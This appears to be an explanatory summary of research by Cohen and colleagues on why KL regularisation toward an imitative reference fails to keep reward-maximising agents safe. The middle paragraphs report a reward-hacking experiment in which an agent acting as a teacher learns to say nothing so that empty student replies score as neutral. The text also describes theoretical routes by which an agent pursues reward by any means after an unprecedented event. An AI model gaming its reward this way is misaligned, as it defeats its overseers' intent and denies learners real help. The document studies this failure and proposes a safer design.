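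The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that might have produced the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that fits the record of that behaviour, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on pursues reward by any means. Both programs fit the record equally well, so the imitator has to give the second some weight.

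If the imitator gives a weight $w$ to a hypothesis about how the person will act, an agent can exploit this by following that hypothesis, which adds at most $\ln(1/w)$ nats of KL divergence over the whole future. For a weight of one in a million, this bound is 13.8 nats, whether the agent follows the hypothesis for a minute or for years. The bound depends on how short a program can describe the event and the goal, and hardly on how much data the imitator has seen. More data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the safe KL limit extremely slowly.

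No real system can run this imitator, so the theorem is a warning about careful imitation in general. To test part of the argument in practice, the researchers trained an agent with Mixtral, a large language model, as both its reference and its environment. The agent wrote the teacher's side of a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Its total KL budget was 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token episode.

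The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies, which the tone classifier scored as neutral, earning the agent half the maximum reward. The first few silences used most of the agent's allowed divergence from the reference policy. After that, the reference also predicted silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained model's teaching in 85 per cent of comparisons with the agent allowed 10 nats of divergence, and in 89 per cent with the agent allowed 20.

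A budget of 10 nats permits behaviour that the reference would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent even that often, though they did not measure it. Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, even though the KL per token was lower. The experiment supports the claim that agents exploit simple patterns that an imitator fails to rule out, but the agent was much too weak to test the claim that agents pursue reward by any means.

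Limiting total variation would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit the only actions that gain probability are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted person. They propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. If the truth is among those hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the person. The imitator's probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. These requests become rare over time, but nobody has yet found a practical way to build the imitator.
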